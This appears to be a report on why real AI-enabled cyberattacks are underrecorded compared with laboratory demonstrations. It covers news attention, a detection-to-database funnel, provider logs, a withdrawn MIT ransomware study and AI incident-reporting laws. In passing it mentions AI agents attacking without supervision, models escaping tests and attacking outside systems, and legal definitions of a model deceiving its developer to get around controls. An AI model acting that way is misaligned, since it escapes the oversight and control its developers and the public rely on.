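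Demonstrations often make simpler stories too, because one organisation tests one model and announces a result. The Mexican breach, by contrast, involved an unknown attacker, two companies' models and several alleged victims that denied it had happened. A journalist would need several paragraphs just to explain what was in dispute.

Official attention may depend less on whether an incident has a clear central actor. In the AI Incident Database, Richards and colleagues found that incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, seemed to create the greatest demand for a response and for new laws. Many incidents in which a major technology company had both built and deployed the system drew few or no formal responses. The database is far from a representative sample, and only 48 of its 962 incidents had a response on record, but one would expect the opposite pattern if officials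 followed the best-known names.

Lists of news values have the same limitation as lists of famous AI cases. Harcup and O'Neill studied stories that newspapers had printed, so they could see what these had in common but not whether rejected stories shared the same qualities. An editor may also add drama to a story after choosing it for another reason. The list is useful for generating predictions, but it doesn't show how much weight each value has, and comparing a surprising test with a damaging attack requires those weights.

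### How attention spreads

Reactions to an event can themselves attract further attention. Kasperson and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, described how scientists, journalists, campaigners and public agencies can strengthen or weaken alarm about a hazard as they pass on information about it. The consequences, such as falling sales, new regulation or distrust of a whole industry, can then spread well beyond the people the event originally affected.

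The fall in Indian software companies' shares after the Mythos announcement looks like such an effect. The security firm Expel's reassuring response to JadePuffer was an attempt to reduce alarm. But Kasperson and colleagues proposed the framework without testing it, and it can describe almost any outcome afterwards, because an event's fame can be attributed to people amplifying it and its obscurity to people playing it down. On its own, the framework gives no reason to expect more amplification for demonstrations than for attacks.

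Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, proposed a more specific process, the availability cascade. When people hear others express concern about a danger, the danger comes to mind more easily and so seems more plausible, and they express concern themselves. Some people join in because they assume that others know something, and some do so to protect their reputations, since doubting a popular fear can make a person look callous or ignorant. Activists, companies or officials who understand the process can deliberately start a cascade or speed it up.

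Kuran and Sunstein relied on case studies, including the alarm over buried chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State. A demonstration or an attack could start an availability cascade, but a demonstration may have an early advantage because the organisation behind it is ready to talk about it.

The official response to Mythos could have been a cascade, in which later authorities acted mainly because earlier ones had. American and European financial authorities both reacted soon after the announcement, but they could also have done so because each had independently read the test results and found them worrying. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, so at least one public body had its own evidence.

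### Competition for space in the news

An event's coverage also depends on what else happens that day. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, studied about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. They compared disasters that happened when other events, such as the Olympic Games, filled American television news with disasters at quieter times. The Olympics have no bearing on how much help an earthquake's victims need, so any difference in relief probably came from the difference in coverage.

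A disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many casualties as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of receiving American relief. The type of disaster mattered even more for coverage. A food shortage had to kill almost 40,000 times as many people as a volcanic eruption to have the same chance of appearing on the news.

Of the news studies described here, this one gives the best evidence of cause and effect, because the timing of the Olympics is nearly random with respect to disasters. It suggests that some AI-enabled attacks go unnoticed only because they become public in a busy news week. Gambit's technical report on the Mexican breach came out in the same week as the Mythos announcement and may have lost coverage to it.

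Eisensee and Strömberg's result concerns unrelated stories, such as the Olympics and an earthquake. It predicts that a large unrelated story will reduce coverage of both AI-enabled attacks and laboratory demonstrations, but it doesn't settle whether a famous demonstration takes coverage away from attacks. A demonstration could equally increase coverage of an attack, because an editor who has just covered one story about AI and hacking may want a follow-up, as SecurityWeek's article on PromptLock and the real extortion campaign suggests.

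### Which real attacks should break through?

These studies suggest that attention will vary more among attacks than between attacks and demonstrations. An attack is likely to become widely known if it is the first of its kind, endangers people or essential services, or has a victim whom readers can picture. The predictions below are inferences from the research, not measurements.

| Kind of attack | What should help | What should hinder | Expected general news coverage |
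|---|---|---|---|
| First attack of its kind that an AI agent runs | Novelty, a short and surprising story | Victim may be unknown to readers | High, falling as similar cases follow |
| Disruption of a hospital or water supply | Dread, people in visible danger | AI's role may be hard to establish | High, even if the method is old |
| Deepfake fraud against a named person or company | Identifiable victim, simple story | Similar earlier cases | High for early or very large cases, otherwise low |
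| Theft of millions of personal records | Large number of people affected | No individual victim, delayed or invisible harm | Brief, unless people later suffer losses |
| AI-written phishing or malware that defenders block | Very little | Routine, no harm, AI hard to notice | Almost none |

Predictions from the research differ most for attacks that are harmful but not new. If identifiable victims matter most, the fiftieth attack on a hospital would still make the news if patients suffered, whereas editors would lose interest well before then if novelty matters more. In that second case, coverage per attack will fall as AI-enabled attacks become more common, even if the total harm rises. New demonstrations could then take up a growing share of the news, because researchers can keep looking for abilities that nobody has shown before.

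Well-known cases fit parts of the table. JadePuffer made the news as the first of its kind, and the August 2025 extortion campaign combined a new method with victims that included hospitals. But these cases can't test the table, because they were already famous and could have shaped it.

A fairer test would use all 289 attacks in the dataset. People who had not seen the coverage would rate a short description of each attack for novelty, danger, simplicity and how easily they could picture a victim. Researchers would then count the articles about each attack and check which ratings predicted the count. Repeating this with demonstrations would show whether attacks and demonstrations with similar ratings get similar coverage.

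### Who prepares the story for the press

None of the theories about readers' minds fully accounts for the work of publicizing an event. A laboratory can choose the date of its announcement, prepare charts and summaries, and offer journalists a researcher to interview. Anthropic's comparison of how Mythos and its predecessor performed on Firefox was easy to put in a headline, but the conditions of that test take longer to explain.

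Laboratories can also gain from the attention. A striking result may bring a university team citations and funding, and it can attract customers to an AI company whose model performed well. A security firm that finds a new kind of malicious software can present itself as the first to recognise a danger that its products address. These incentives affect which results become public and how strongly the publisher describes them, though they don't make the results false.

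A victim, by contrast, often has reasons to keep quiet, such as fear of lawsuits or of losing customers. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, a commentary from the market research firm Forrester, says that even security companies disclose their own breaches only when forced to.

However, AI companies also regularly publish accounts of criminals misusing their products, which can be embarrassing. In its report on the Chinese espionage campaign, Anthropic told potential customers that spies had used Claude extensively. It also disclosed its models' break-ins during tests. Anthropic would not have published either account if it were interested only in flattering demonstrations.

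Forrester credits AI companies for disclosing misuse but still regards the reports as marketing. Lack of trust discourages businesses from adopting AI, and a misuse report shows that the company detected the attacker, stopped the activity and added safeguards. On this view, the company accepts some embarrassment in return for a reputation for openness. A report of a sophisticated attack may also advertise, intentionally or not, how capable the model is.

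Forrester's interpretation explains the company's reports of attackers it caught better than it explains the company's disclosures of its own failures. It also leaves out attacks that outsiders discovered first, such as the Mexican breach. Public disclosures cannot show how much AI companies leave unpublished.

Good preparation can help publicize real attacks as well as demonstrations. Anthropic had about two months to prepare its account of the espionage campaign. Sysdig gave JadePuffer its memorable name. Gambit, a young company with a reputation to build, produced the detailed breakdown of the stolen Mexican records. All three companies had figures, a spokesperson and something to gain.

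Whether an event has such a publisher may therefore matter more than whether it took place in a laboratory. This would help explain why some attacks became famous and most demonstrations did not, since many research teams have neither a press office nor a well-known product. Researchers could examine this by sorting the 289 attacks by who first disclosed them. If attacks that AI companies and security firms announced received more coverage than equally harmful ones that victims or courts revealed, the publisher would be a likely reason.

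### What studies of AI news have measured

The broadest evidence on news about AI risks comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected English-language articles that national news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They obtained the text of 42,853 articles, after losing many others to paywalls and broken links. They then used GPT-4o to identify 16,312 articles that described at least one negative effect of AI and to sort the effects into categories.

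About half of those articles (50.6%) mentioned risks to society, such as job losses and political manipulation. Another 32.9% mentioned legal and rights-related risks, including privacy and discrimination. Only 7.2% mentioned existential risks, such as human extinction or loss of control over AI. Allaham and colleagues concluded that the press seemed more concerned with present, tangible risks than with warnings about superintelligence.

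This counts against the idea that journalists generally prefer hypothetical dangers to real ones. It says much less about hacking. Two of the researchers sorted a sample of 1,060 statements by hand, and the small numbers for crime and security are striking:

- 100 concerned deception and manipulation, which includes fraud
- 38 concerned existential risks
- 29 concerned security weaknesses
- 11 concerned criminal activities such as cyberattacks

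The worldwide percentages don't show attacks separately. Allaham and colleagues counted criminal activities under legal and rights-related risks. They put security weaknesses under system and operational risks, but left that category out of the main results because GPT-4o recognised only 49% of the statements that human readers had placed there. They also defined a negative effect as actual or possible harm, so a story about a theft and a story about a possible theft would count equally.

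The study also ended too early to cover most of the attacks in Miessler's dataset, and it excluded technical blogs, where much of the discussion of individual attacks takes place. Repeating it for 2025 and 2026, with separate categories for attacks and tests, would be far more informative.

No known experiment has tested any of these mechanisms on AI-enabled attacks. The closest one concerns stories about AI as a threat to human existence, not hacking. In a simple experiment on hacking, researchers could give people the same account of an AI agent breaking into a company, but tell half of them that a criminal was responsible and the other half that it was a test. They could also vary whether the account named a victim and whether it called the event the first of its kind. A week later, they would ask participants what they remembered, how common they thought such attacks were and what they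 wanted the government to do.

Such an experiment would measure how readers respond to a story they have already seen. To find out which story an editor would publish, researchers would have to offer newsrooms matched accounts of attacks and tests, or get records of the stories editors turned down.

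## Where do real incidents drop out of view?

Editors can only choose among attacks that somebody has made public, and most attacks are probably never made public. Before an attack can appear in a public list of AI incidents, somebody has to notice it, work out that the attacker used AI, and release an account of it. The people or software that compile the list then have to find that account. Researchers who run a laboratory demonstration know from the start what the AI did and usually want others to hear about it. Demonstrations could therefore be overrepresented in the public record even if journalists and officials had no preference for them.

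*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes this path as a funnel with six stages: detection, attribution to AI, recording, disclosure, capture by a database, and a check that the event fits the database's definition of an incident. Combining recording with disclosure, and capture with the final check, leaves four stages.

### From 1,000 attacks to nine

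Mengesha and colleagues don't report how many incidents get through each stage, and nobody appears to have measured this for AI-enabled attacks. The rates in this example are invented to show how quickly losses build up across the stages.

| Stage | Invented pass rate | Attacks left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody detects the attack | 60% | 600 |
| Somebody establishes that the attacker used AI | 20% | 120 |
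| Somebody records the attack and discloses it | 15% | 18 |
| A database includes it | 50% | 9 |

Because the rates multiply, fewer than 1% of the attacks reach the database. If investigators became twice as good at recognising AI, the second rate would rise to 40% and the database would list 18 attacks. Anyone relying on the database would conclude that attacks had doubled, although attackers had done nothing differently.

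A change of that size would be enough to produce most of the rise in Miessler's dataset, which has about 2.2 times as many attacks for 2026 as for 2025. It may not have done so, since the real rates are unknown and attackers had better tools in 2026.

The rates also differ between kinds of attack, and these differences compound across stages. An attack with half the usual chance of passing each of the four stages has one-sixteenth of the usual chance of reaching the database. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to include sudden, dramatic and new incidents in which AI obviously played a part, especially if the victims speak English and have the resources to complain publicly. They expect databases to miss slow or diffuse harm, and harm to people in places that get little coverage. These expectations are judgements rather than measurements.

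### Attacks that nobody notices

Criminals who use ransomware have to reveal the attack to get paid, so their victims nearly always find out. Spies and data thieves do best if nobody notices, and copying a file leaves the original in place. Extortion is therefore more likely to be detected than espionage, whether or not the attacker used AI.

Failed attacks are also easy to miss. When a filter blocks an AI-written phishing email, nobody is likely to investigate who or what wrote it. An organisation without security staff may not notice even a successful break-in.

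Good records don't guarantee detection either. Anthropic had them and still took seven months to notice one of its own test break-ins. Detection is much harder for a small company with incomplete logs.

### Why it is hard to prove that an attacker used AI

Victims seldom see an attacker's tools, and a phishing email written by a language model looks much like any other. In 2025, for example, the FBI's complaint centre received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and about 4,400 of them (6%) mentioned AI. Yet about 62,000 concerned a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The real share involving AI is probably higher than 6%, but how much higher can't be determined from the complaints, because a victim who believed a generated photograph was real has no reason to mention AI.

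Security investigators have more evidence. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, Jan Wehner's June 2026 article in the newsletter The Attack Surface, describes the main kinds of trace that AI use can leave. Malicious code may look as though an AI coding tool wrote it. The attacker may work faster than a person could. Some malware contacts a language model while it runs, as LAMEHUG does to obtain new code.

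All of these traces have limits. Comments typical of AI-written code suggest that AI wrote the program, but not that it chose the victim or ran the attack. Speed alone proves little, because ordinary automated tools are fast too. In the JadePuffer case, the 31-second repair was persuasive because it fixed an error the attacker had just encountered. A call to a language model is stronger evidence, but it appears only if the malware itself uses one. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice and then types the commands by hand leaves no such trace.

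Attackers can also remove traces or fake them, and AI may help them do so. Even if investigators recover an AI model from malicious software, they may struggle to establish what the model was for. *FALC* (2026), a research agenda for AI forensics, lists the function of AI inside malware among the questions that require new methods. Researchers have developed techniques for explaining why a model produced a given output, but nobody has yet evaluated these techniques as forensic evidence.

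Difficulties with attribution can distort the mix of recorded attacks as well as the total. Suppose an agent ran 100 of the 1,000 attacks in the example and AI only assisted a person in the other 900. Investigators detect 60% of both kinds. They recognise AI in 80% of the detected agent attacks, because of their speed and code, but in only 13% of the detected assisted ones. They therefore link 48 agent attacks and about 70 assisted ones to AI. Agents account for about 40% of these, although they ran only 10% of all the attacks.

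A similar effect may have raised the share of attacks in Miessler's dataset that AI partly or fully ran. Correcting for it would require knowing how often investigators miss a criminal's use of a chatbot.

### What AI companies can see

Provider logs, an AI company's own records of what users asked its models to do, are the clearest evidence that an attacker used AI. They contain the attacker's requests, so the company doesn't have to infer AI use from traces. The logs also show differences between users that would be hard to see from a victim's network. Anthropic, for example, found that the most dangerous users differed from others in the techniques they asked for, but not in the product they used to reach the model.

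Logs are more useful when investigators can combine them with evidence from victims. Google's threat intelligence team compares records of Gemini use with malware from real attacks, so it can see both the request and the result.

But provider logs don't cover models that attackers run themselves. Many developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer then receives no record of what the user asks. New York University's ransomware prototype worked this way. According to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*, a complete attack used about 23,000 tokens, which would have cost around 70 cents with a commercial model. Attackers would therefore have little financial reason to switch to an open-weight model, but they might do so to avoid the provider's logs.

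The Attack Surface gives three conditions under which attackers are likely to leave commercial models:

- open-weight models become roughly as cost-effective
- commercial safeguards become too strict for an attacker to work around
- most attacks don't need the best models in order to succeed

The lone operator in Taiwan fits the second condition but had trouble with weaker local models, which shows why others may stay with commercial ones for now.

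Even attackers who use commercial models can divide the work among several companies' models, so that each company sees only part of the attack. In the Mexican case, Gambit could connect the attacker's use of Claude and GPT models because the attacker had left so much material exposed.

### Attacks that stay private

After an attack, the victim and any security firm it hires usually hold the evidence. Many victims never investigate thoroughly enough to learn whether the attacker used AI, since restoring service is more urgent. Those that do find out often have little reason to tell anyone.

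The Attack Surface cites a US Department of Justice finding that victims report 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement. The figure happens to match the third rate in the invented example, but it measures reports to the police rather than public disclosure. The police may keep a complaint confidential, and a security firm may publish details of an attack that the victim never reported.

Consumers report fraud even less often. Mengesha and colleagues cite research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, which found that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. A person who loses a few hundred dollars to a cloned voice may be too embarrassed to report it or see no chance of getting the money back. Fraud against individuals is therefore probably one of the largest gaps in the record, although it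 is among the simplest uses of AI.

Large financial companies have the opposite problem, because the law requires them to disclose breaches but many failed attacks remain private. The telecommunications company Verizon compiles a yearly report on breaches from its own investigations, the police, insurers and other sources. In one year's data, about 87% of the incidents at financial organisations with at least 1,000 employees were confirmed breaches, and in the next year's data 96% were. Attackers almost certainly don't succeed that often. Mengesha and colleagues think these companies mostly deal with unsuccessful attacks internally, so they never reach Verizon's sources.

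### What security firms choose to publish

Much of what the public knows about hacking comes from companies that sell protection against it. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) tested whether this affects which attacks become known. They collected 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, 629 from security firms and 71 from independent research centres. For each report, they recorded whom the attackers had targeted, where the victims were and which government it blamed.

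Security firms' reports on attacks serve partly as advertising, so firms probably favour attacks with an unusual technique, a prominent victim or a notorious attacker. Charities, activists and journalists rarely buy expensive security services, so attacks on them are likely to appear less often.

Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, and 22 (4%) focused on one. Eight tracked the targeted use of commercial spyware, surveillance software that companies sell to governments. Over roughly the same years, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found infrastructure for such spyware in 12 countries in 2012 and 51 in 2018.

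The commercial reports also had geographical gaps. They described three attacks on civil society in Africa, all in Egypt, and none in South America. The much smaller set of independent reports described twelve in Africa and six in Latin America. When commercial reports attributed an attack on civil society to a government, they named China, Russia or Iran in 88% of cases. The independent reports named other governments more often than they named these three.

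Nobody knows what share of all hacking targets civil society, so a low percentage doesn't prove neglect by itself. Stronger evidence comes from the coverage of APT28, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence. Citizen Lab found that 21% of the targets in one of the group's phishing campaigns were from civil society and 24% were from governments. Yet only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and two gave it priority. A share of targets is not directly comparable with a share of reports, but someone who read only the commercial reports would easily underestimate how often the group targeted journalists and activists.

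Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that independent centres are biased too, because they concentrate on civil society, and that counting reports cannot establish that commercial interests caused the pattern. They added three case studies to support their explanation, but a firm might also miss attacks on activists simply because it has few activist customers and so sees little of their networks.

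The study doesn't cover AI, and its data end before language models became useful to attackers. If firms still apply the same criteria, a new use of AI could earn a report for an attack on a victim they would otherwise ignore, because the technique is unusual. A routine voice-cloning scam against a small charity would be less likely to get a report, because it involves no new technique or prominent victim, and usually no notorious attacker.

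### How attacks get into databases

A published account can still fail to reach a database. The AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions when Mengesha and colleagues examined it, and 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of them. Most contributors told the database's staff that they submitted articles they happened to come across, though some also searched for them. Richards and colleagues report that the most active contributors are current or former editors of the database. The database's coverage therefore depends heavily on what a small number of people read.

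The OECD's monitor has wider coverage but more duplicates. Its software processes news in four-day periods, so it may treat a later article about the same attack as a new event. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor. Some of that difference comes from duplicates and from articles that describe a trend rather than one event.

The databases can contain little on a specific subject, such as attacks on banks and other large financial organisations. Mengesha and colleagues searched for AI-enabled attacks that had led to data breaches at financial organisations with more than 1,000 employees. For the year from November 2023, they found one entry in the AI Incident Database and three in the OECD's monitor. For the following year, they found two and four.

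Verizon's data for the same two years contain 117 and 50 breaches at large financial organisations. These figures don't show how many AI-enabled attacks are missing from the databases, because Verizon doesn't record which breaches involved AI. One database entry can also cover several breaches. The AI Incident Database's two entries for the second year, for instance, described an estimated 11 to 42 breaches.

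There were so few matches that one extra news story could look like a large rise. Mengesha and colleagues concluded that the evidence could not show whether the danger to these organisations was growing or shrinking. The databases also depend on news coverage, so they are likely to miss attacks described only in a security firm's technical report or in a local newspaper in a language few contributors read.

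### Why demonstrations lose less

The first three stages hardly affect a published demonstration. The researchers don't need to detect it, they know which model they used, and they disclose it by publishing. If 1,000 published demonstrations had the same 50% chance of entering a database as the disclosed attacks in the example, 500 would be recorded, compared with nine of the 1,000 attacks. This difference would arise even if no one found demonstrations more interesting than attacks.

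Real databases would accept a smaller share, because most require harm or a near miss. Some tests are still included. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. Three of the 12 matches for 2025 were reports of safety tests.

Demonstrations can also drop out of view, and the comparison doesn't account for this. AI companies, governments and testing organisations can decide not to publish a result, and a research team may abandon an experiment that didn't work. A fair comparison would start with every test and every attack. But a laboratory that withholds a result still knows about it, whereas the victim of an undetected attack doesn't know that it happened.

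### Who holds the evidence, and will it last?

*The Attack Surface* identifies six sources of information about AI and hacking. Four mainly show what AI or the available tools can do, or what criminals want from them. Only the other two, provider logs and traces of attacks, regularly connect AI with a particular attack.

| Source | Who holds it | What could make it less useful |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | AI companies, governments and testing organisations | Models become too good for the tests, or testers withhold results |
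| Searches for flaws and authorised break-in tests | AI companies, security firms and organisations testing their own networks | Commercial interests decide what gets published |
| Open-source hacking tools | Anyone | Authors stop releasing tools, or better models build their own |
| Criminal forums and marketplaces | Researchers and firms that monitor them | Criminals move to private channels |
| Traces of attacks | Victims and the security firms they hire | Attackers hide or fake the traces |
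| Provider logs | AI companies | Attackers run their own models or split work between companies |

Forums are useful for checking what criminals think, but the information ages quickly. One study of forum conversations from January to July 2025 found that criminals were generally sceptical about AI's value for attacks, but a year later The Attack Surface described the study as probably out of date. Sophisticated attackers rarely discuss their methods on these forums.

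Wehner is more optimistic about tracking what AI can do than about tracking how attackers use it. Testers are struggling to keep up but can design harder evaluations, whereas nobody can make attackers continue to use a model whose owner keeps logs. Both predictions are one analyst's judgement rather than a measured trend.

Later cases support part of the article's prediction. The Taiwanese operator's move to local models fits it, but outside investigators could still observe both that operation and the campaign against online stores in detail. Careless attackers can therefore reveal a great deal even when an AI company sees little. Because careful attackers probably won't reveal as much, such evidence will tend to make attackers as a group seem more careless than they are.

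If attribution gets harder, the record could hide a real increase in attacks. In the invented example, attacks could double to 2,000 while the share that investigators attribute to AI fell from 20% to 10%, and the database would still list nine incidents. Officials would then have plenty of new test results but no sign in the record that attacks were increasing. With little else available, they might come to rely more on demonstrations even if they didn't prefer them.

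Security firms and AI companies hold most of the information on real attacks and decide what to release. An outsider can repeat a test on an open-weight model or study an open-source tool, but usually cannot check a company's account of what its own users did.

### Counting attacks that did not involve AI

Counts can also be too high, because they may include attacks in which AI played no known part. For example, researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security examined 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024. Their April 2025 working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues), attributed 2,272 of the attacks, or 80.83%, to attackers who used AI.

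The paper classified whole criminal groups as users of AI and counted all of each group's attacks, without showing that AI had played a part in each one. Its table lists eight groups, whose attacks add up to exactly 2,272. The largest, LockBit, accounted for 815.

The evidence for classifying the groups was also thin. For four of the eight, including LockBit, the table cites only a US government overview of the group. For Akira, which contributed 314 attacks, it cites a web page with the phrase "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025" in its title. That is a prediction about a later period than the paper's figure covers.

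FunkSec, whose code shows signs of AI, contributed 74 attacks, or 2.6% of the total. Other groups may have used AI without leaving traces, so the data can't support a precise figure for the share of attacks that used AI.

The wording grew stronger as the claim spread. The statistic covered attacks by groups that used AI, but the paper's subtitle called 80% of ransomware attacks "AI-driven". By September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) said that AI had "powered" the attacks and that criminals were using AI agents to run whole campaigns.

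Security researchers then criticized the paper. Kevin Beaumont, who tracks many of the groups, called it "absolutely ridiculous" and said that it described, without evidence, almost every major ransomware group as using AI, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). Beaumont also objected that the paper described Emotet, malware that had been gone for years, as driven by AI. Another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, ridiculed the methodology. The paper also gave WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, although both were 2017 outbreaks that spread by following fixed instructions.

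MIT Sloan withdrew the paper later in 2025 and said it was being updated. It also removed references to the paper from its own article about the research, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*. Siegel responded that the main points were that criminals were using AI more, that researchers should find a way to measure this, and that companies could prepare. Techzine reported that critics also saw a possible conflict of interest, because two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which funded the collaboration.

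Some of the criticism went too far in the other direction. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont as saying that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing" and that attackers still mostly got in through stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. But how attackers get into a network doesn't show whether AI helped them write code or choose what to steal. The JadePuffer extortion became public the following summer.

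Inflated claims could make people doubt sound reports too, because most readers cannot check either and both often come from organisations with something to sell. Experts quoted in the coverage warned that papers like the MIT one undermine confidence in cybersecurity research. Later in 2025, an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet*, grouped the MIT paper with a second disputed report and advised security teams to focus only on proven threats. A team that followed this advice too literally could have dismissed good early evidence of the attacks that came in 2026.

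The withdrawn figure may also have left people who never heard about the criticism with an exaggerated idea of how often criminals used AI. Pixel Envy points out that TechRadar had earlier reported that only 20% of ransomware was "not powered by A.I.", and that its later story about the withdrawal neither mentioned nor linked to that article.

Nobody appears to have measured either effect. The experts' warning is plausible, but it is a prediction about how readers will react, and one opinion article shows only how its writer reacted. Researchers could measure the loss of credibility by telling half the participants in a study about the withdrawn paper, then asking all of them to judge a well-documented report of a real attack.

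## What must be reported, and what would make the record fuller?

Most of what the public knows about AI-enabled attacks comes from organisations that chose to publish it, but some laws require reports. Cybersecurity laws make victims report serious break-ins, whatever tools the attacker used. Newer AI laws make the developers of the most powerful models report severe harm. When a criminal uses a chatbot or an agent in an ordinary attack, the victim usually doesn't have to mention AI and the developer usually doesn't have to report the attack.

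### Who has to report, and to whom

The first four rows of this table cover AI laws. The last three cover rules that apply whether or not the attacker used AI.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | To whom | Deadline | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | EU AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Without undue delay | No duty to publish |
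| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | National authorities | 15 days, less for the gravest cases | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Only anonymised totals |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Only anonymised totals, from 2028 |
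| EU's NIS2 directive | Larger organisations in essential sectors | Significant cyber incident | National cybersecurity authority or response team | Warning in 24 hours, report in 72, final report in a month | Only if authorities decide to inform it |
| US securities disclosure | Companies with registered securities | Cyber incident that matters to investors | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Four business days after the company decides it is material | Yes |
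| US critical-infrastructure rule (pending) | Organisations the final rule covers | Qualifying incident or ransom payment | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | 72 hours, or 24 after a ransom payment | No, individual reports are confidential |

Reports under Articles 55 and 73 of the AI Act go to different parts of the EU system, and Mengesha and colleagues note that no body has a mandate to combine or publish them. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. Article 73 covers only those systems, so it will probably produce few reports before those dates. The postponement does not cover general-purpose models, and Article 55 already applies.

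California's law has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- somebody gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), and this causes death or injury
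- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight".

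New York uses nearly the same definitions but a much shorter deadline of 72 hours. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that this period begins once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred. Both states also give developers 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if a critical safety incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Failing to report in New York can cost a developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

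New York is preparing to enforce its law. The state opened a registration portal on 10 November, and its attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a law on incident reporting for frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

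CISA proposed the US incident-reporting rule for critical infrastructure in April 2024, missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it, and sent it to the White House on 1 October 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that it was still under review on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

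### A theft from a hospital

Suppose a criminal uses a commercial AI model to break into a California hospital and copy 200,000 patients' records. The criminal directs each stage, a listed company owns the hospital, and nobody is physically hurt.

| Who | Must they report the breach? | Must they report the AI's part? | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Yes, under health privacy law | No | The number of patients and a general type of breach |
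| Listed owner | Yes, if it matters to investors | Only if that part itself matters to investors | A description of the breach and its effects |
| Security firm the hospital hires | No | No | Nothing, unless the hospital agrees |
| AI developer | No | No | Nothing, unless the developer chooses to publish |

HIPAA, the American health privacy law, gives the hospital up to 60 days to tell patients, the federal health department and local media. The department lists large breaches on its website. The critical-infrastructure rule could also require the hospital to report to CISA within 72 hours. In *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026), the email-security vendor Paubox advises health organisations to plan for both deadlines, but notes that the rule's scope is still open.

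The developer may know more about the attack than the hospital does, since the developer's logs could contain every request the criminal made. But the theft is not a critical safety incident under California's law, because a person supervised the attack and the harm falls far below 50 serious injuries or $1 billion.

Making the attack worse would not necessarily change this. If the criminal also disabled the hospital's systems and a patient died, the developer would still not have lost control of the model, because the model did what its user wanted. If an agent ran the whole attack without supervision, as in the JadePuffer case, the attack would meet the condition about human oversight but still cause too little damage to qualify. The 24-hour duty would not apply either, since it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents.

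California also lets members of the public report incidents, so the hospital or its security firm could send in what it knew. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but doesn't have to review those from the public.

In the EU, NIS2 would require a large hospital to warn its national authority within 24 hours. The hospital's final report, due a month later, would cover the likely cause. The hospital could mention AI there, but the report has no specific question about it. The developer may also have to report under Article 55, but this is less clear. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which could cover stolen medical records. But the definition refers to an incident or malfunction of an AI system, and a model that follows a criminal's instructions has not obviously malfunctioned.

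### Break-ins below the threshold

The state said that even the Hugging Face break-in did not meet California's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

On 18 November, California published recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. The announcement, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), presents the recommendations as a response to dozens of cases in which models escaped tests and attacked outside systems. A lower reporting threshold for escapes might not cover the hospital theft, because the model never left its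 user's control.

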